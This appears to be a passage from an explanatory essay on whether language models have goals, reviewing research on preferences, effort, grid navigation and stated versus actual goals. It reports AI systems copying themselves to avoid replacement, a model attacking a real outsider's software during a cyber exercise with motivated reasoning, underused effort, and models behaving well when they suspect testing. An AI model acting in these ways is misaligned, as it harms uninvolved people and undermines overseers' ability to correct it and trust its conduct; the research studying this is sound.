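Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in a model's activations. They repeatedly had the model, Gemma-3-27B, choose between two tasks, used its choices to score each task, and found a pattern in its activations that predicted the scores. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the predicted scores of tasks about cheese, and the model's choices shifted to match. The model chose a task about 99% of the time when they strengthened the pattern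 for that task and weakened it for the other, and about 1% of the time when they did the reverse. Changing the pattern provides much better evidence than reading activations alone, because it shows that the pattern helps produce the choice.

Gilg and colleagues also told the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The pattern they had found in the Assistant still predicted the evil character's preferences, though only weakly (0.24), and changing it steered the choices of every character they tried. They found no clear sign of preferences common to all the characters. The characters therefore seem to share some of the mechanism that produces preferences, but largely differ in what they prefer.

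*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes work by Douglas and colleagues, who list other things a model might identify with, such as a single running copy, its whole lineage or a collective. They argue that changing what a model identifies with can change its behaviour as much as changing its goals can.

The predictive definition applies to any system that an observer marks off from its surroundings, so goals need not belong to only one system. Suppose a taxi driver goes to the station on one trip and the hospital on the next. The goal of reaching the station predicts the driver's turns on the first trip, while the goal of going wherever the passenger asks predicts the whole day's driving. Likewise, the agent booking a flight has the goal of booking it, and the model has at most a more general goal of following prompts. The prompt has no goal because it does nothing by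 itself. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly argues that agency belongs to the whole AI system and not to the computer or phone it runs on.

Mistakes about whose goal a chatbot is pursuing can matter. In 2025, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when researchers were about to replace it, and concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. Apollo's researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then let it read that the company had dropped that aim and was replacing the chatbot for that reason. They also let it read how it might copy itself.

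Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't first make sure nobody can stop them. An experimenter could test whether survival was an end or a means by giving the chatbot a goal that its replacement would serve better. If it still copied itself, the goal of surviving, not the goal in the prompt, would predict this.

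### Measuring effort with blocks

Even when a prompt states a goal, a model may not use its abilities fully to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues measured this use in eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (full use).

The models worked with three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each reading had a standard error of a tenth of the block's height. For a 9-centimetre block, that is 0.9 centimetres for one reading and 0.3 for the average of nine, so repeated measurements give a more accurate estimate.

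To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each built from the two blocks that would look tallest given errors like those. A model that measured as carefully when building the tower as it did when measuring was its only task would score about 1.

There were three other tasks. The first was to split the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. The second was to split them and then build the towers, and the third was to do both without knowing the blocks' heights at the start. During the building, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

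Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but much less than full use of its abilities would have.

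The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model. But Everitt and colleagues tested only the goals they had put in the prompts. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that measured once may have been trading off two goals, and "build a decent tower with little effort" would predict its behaviour better than "build the tallest tower".

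All the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from April 2025 or earlier. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their actions. We can therefore learn little from the scores about how hard current models try. The method also assumes that a model puts more effort into a short job than into a long one, since otherwise results from the short job would underestimate what the model can do.

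### Finding the way across a grid

Raghu Arghal and colleagues, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 7×7 grids, about 97% of its moves were the best available. This fell to 79% on 15×15 grids and 67% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

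When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal square slightly less often than it did without a key. The goal of reaching the square predicts most of this behaviour, but to predict the rest, we also need to assume that the model tends to move towards keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

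Some wrong moves might also be right for the grid as the model represents it, as with the mouse that didn't see someone move the cheese. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

These matches are suggestive, but some will be coincidences, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Over all moves, the reconstructed grid predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid (about 83% against 87%). The researchers think this is because they had to reduce approximate locations to single squares. When they altered the activations directly, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They haven't yet shown that the decoded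 map guides the model's moves.

They could also read some of the model's plans from its activations. After the model had reasoned about a route, they predicted its first move correctly 66% of the time. They predicted the first five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

### What models say and what they do

Unlike a mouse, a language model will answer if we ask what its goals are. Its answers would greatly help an observer if they predicted its behaviour.

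In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models from several companies played Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Google's Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its saved plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Across all the models, the average gain was 5.2 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But most of the plans that mentioned it must have been Gemini's, and Gemini mentioned it more often when it already held more territory. The difference may therefore reflect which model was playing or how much territory it already held. A model can also be trying to win without writing that in its plan each turn.

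In other cases, models that behave badly also describe bad goals. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports on models that began to misbehave after further training. When researchers asked these models what their mission would be if they had total agency, the answers included creating chaos, accumulating power and destroying all digital records. Such answers are a useful warning that something is wrong with a model, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do next, because the goals call for different actions.

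The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a case where a model's answers predicted its conduct badly. In July 2026, the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model tried to attack a software project run by a real person with no connection to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the person was real and uninvolved. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

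After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. After sixteen, it still attacked in every run when the researchers let it continue. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked even in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the person was real.

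A model can recognise a harm without having the goal of avoiding it. Anyone who had relied on the model's answers to predict that it would stop would have been wrong every time. The goal "complete the exercise" predicted its conduct much better. The instructions in the summary affected the model's behaviour far more than whom the attack would hurt. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

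Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing the person was simulated, and that the clearly invalid reasons always favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably completing the task, though they say their evidence for this is indirect. They relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what produced the behaviour, and they studied only cybersecurity exercises. Even so, the investigation is a strong reason to judge a model's goals by what it does during a task, and to treat its answers to questions as separate behaviour.

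### Do machines want anything?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed a deliberately minimal sense of "want". An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

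Soares argued that the ability to do long, difficult tasks goes together with wanting in this sense. A plan for such a task can't cover everything that might go wrong, so a system that succeeds has to keep finding new ways back to its target. He added that the target needn't be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Human desires once reliably led to having children, but people with the same desires later invented contraception.

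One reader objected that a system can be very good at working out how to achieve X without wanting X, because it would be just as good at achieving Y if we asked for that instead. We could then control what it wants by changing the prompt. Another pointed out that a chess program won't try to stop you from turning over the board. It pursues checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but only by making moves in the game. Soares's definition seems to make a capable agent want whatever it is working on. That doesn't imply that the agent will want the same thing tomorrow, or that it will resist someone who changes its instructions. The argument that such systems are dangerous depends on at least one of these.

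Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the question in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow summarises their third chapter as arguing that AI has no wants of its own but that we can reason about it as though it did. He thinks the rest of the book treats AI as if it really had preferences. He argues that a computer only follows simple instructions. By Rice's theorem, no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like, but he warns against mistaking our failure to understand a program for evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, that is "a property of its training".

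Fortnow is right that complexity alone doesn't show that a system has goals, since the weather is complex too. But his readers asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If brains only compute, following simple instructions doesn't rule out wanting things. Learning a goal in training doesn't show that the goal is unreal either, since rats also learn to press levers. Rice's theorem may even support attributing goals to models. If we can't tell what a program will do by reading its code, we have more reason to predict its behaviour from its goals, as one reader suggested.

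In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects on different grounds. He distinguishes two things that we call goals, the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a self and its preservation, and the narrow targets of digital systems, which depend on context. In his view, a moth with deceptive wing markings has a stake in deceiving predators, because its genes are more likely to spread if it succeeds. A language model has no such stake, since nothing about its future depends on whether it deceives anyone. If nobody asks it anything, it will sit there "until the end of time". The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes a related argument in Quanta Magazine's essay. He argues that a living thing has to act well to stay in existence, whereas what a chatbot says "has no bearing on what it is".

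These are versions of the teleological accounts of goals, and they have the same strengths and weaknesses here. They give a good reason to doubt that anything goes well or badly for a language model when it fails, but no reason to expect it to stop trying. The attack on the software project would have been no easier to predict if Mythos 5 had had something at stake. Selection also plays some part in making these systems, because training keeps the settings that do well at tasks. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's reply that this selects parameters and training methods, not whole systems struggling to survive. That is a reason to doubt that models have acquired a drive to survive, but it leaves open whether they have acquired one to finish tasks.

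Boudry also quotes the AI Futures Project, which defends talk of AI motives because it is "useful and predictive". List treats this kind of usefulness as evidence of real agency. He starts from Dennett's view that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one, and gives it what we have called the evidential reading. Successful explanations in terms of beliefs and goals indicate that a system is an agent but don't make it one, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. List also compares this to how the success of physics indicates that gravity is real.

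One objection is that a model may answer different users inconsistently, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs or goals. List cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so we need experiments to find out whether it has them. Another objection is that a model is only running an algorithm. List answers that a true description at one level doesn't make a description at a higher level false. For example, we can describe a computer by its electrical currents or by the applications it is running.

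Physicists believe in gravity because theories with it do better than theories without it, not just because it is convenient to talk about. By the same standard, explanations that give a language model a goal must do better than explanations that don't. The explanation without a goal is often something like "it continues the text as this character would". That predicts the tone of a chatbot's replies very well, but it is much less useful for predicting an agent that fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a square, unless we add that the character wants to reach the square. So the usefulness of attributing a goal is good evidence of agency when the explanation needs the goal, and weak evidence otherwise.

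Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to establish by themselves that it has beliefs or desires, and that they must rest on behavioural evidence. Gilg and colleagues' experiment fits this view, since they identified the pattern from the model's choices and tested it by changing those choices.

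### Goals that outlast a task

There is good evidence that language models have goals within a task. Assuming that GPT-OSS-20B wants to reach the goal square predicts its moves far better than chance, in grids of many shapes and when a locked door blocks the way. These goals usually end with the task. The survey *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current systems as responding to prompts without keeping stable goals between interactions, and adds that agents' goals can drift during long tasks.

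Some tendencies last longer. Daily Nous (2025), a philosophy news site, quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which found that Claude avoided harmful activities and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones in several kinds of experiment. But a model's preference when choosing between tasks may not guide it halfway through a difficult one, as the later case of Mythos 5 shows.

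In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and Perszyk (2026) studied what models do when they have to choose their own goals. People gradually explored the options, and different people chose differently. Most of the five models either kept using one solution they had found or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This pattern is stable, but it could reflect a habit rather than a goal. One test would be to make the favoured solution worthless and see whether the model gives it up, as experimenters did with the rats' food.

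The best candidate for a goal that lasts across tasks is completing whatever task the prompt sets. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 varied simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, and when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but it usually stated that its surroundings were fake, which makes its result hard to interpret. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. A strong drive to finish the task, even at an outsider's expense, therefore predicts Mythos 5's behaviour across many exercises of one kind, but we can't attribute that drive to language models in general.

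We can't yet attribute the opposite goal to the better-behaved models either. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they behave as intended. "Avoid harming outsiders" and "behave well when someone is testing you" predict the same conduct in a test that the model recognises, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. To tell the two goals apart, researchers would need a test that the models don't recognise as one.
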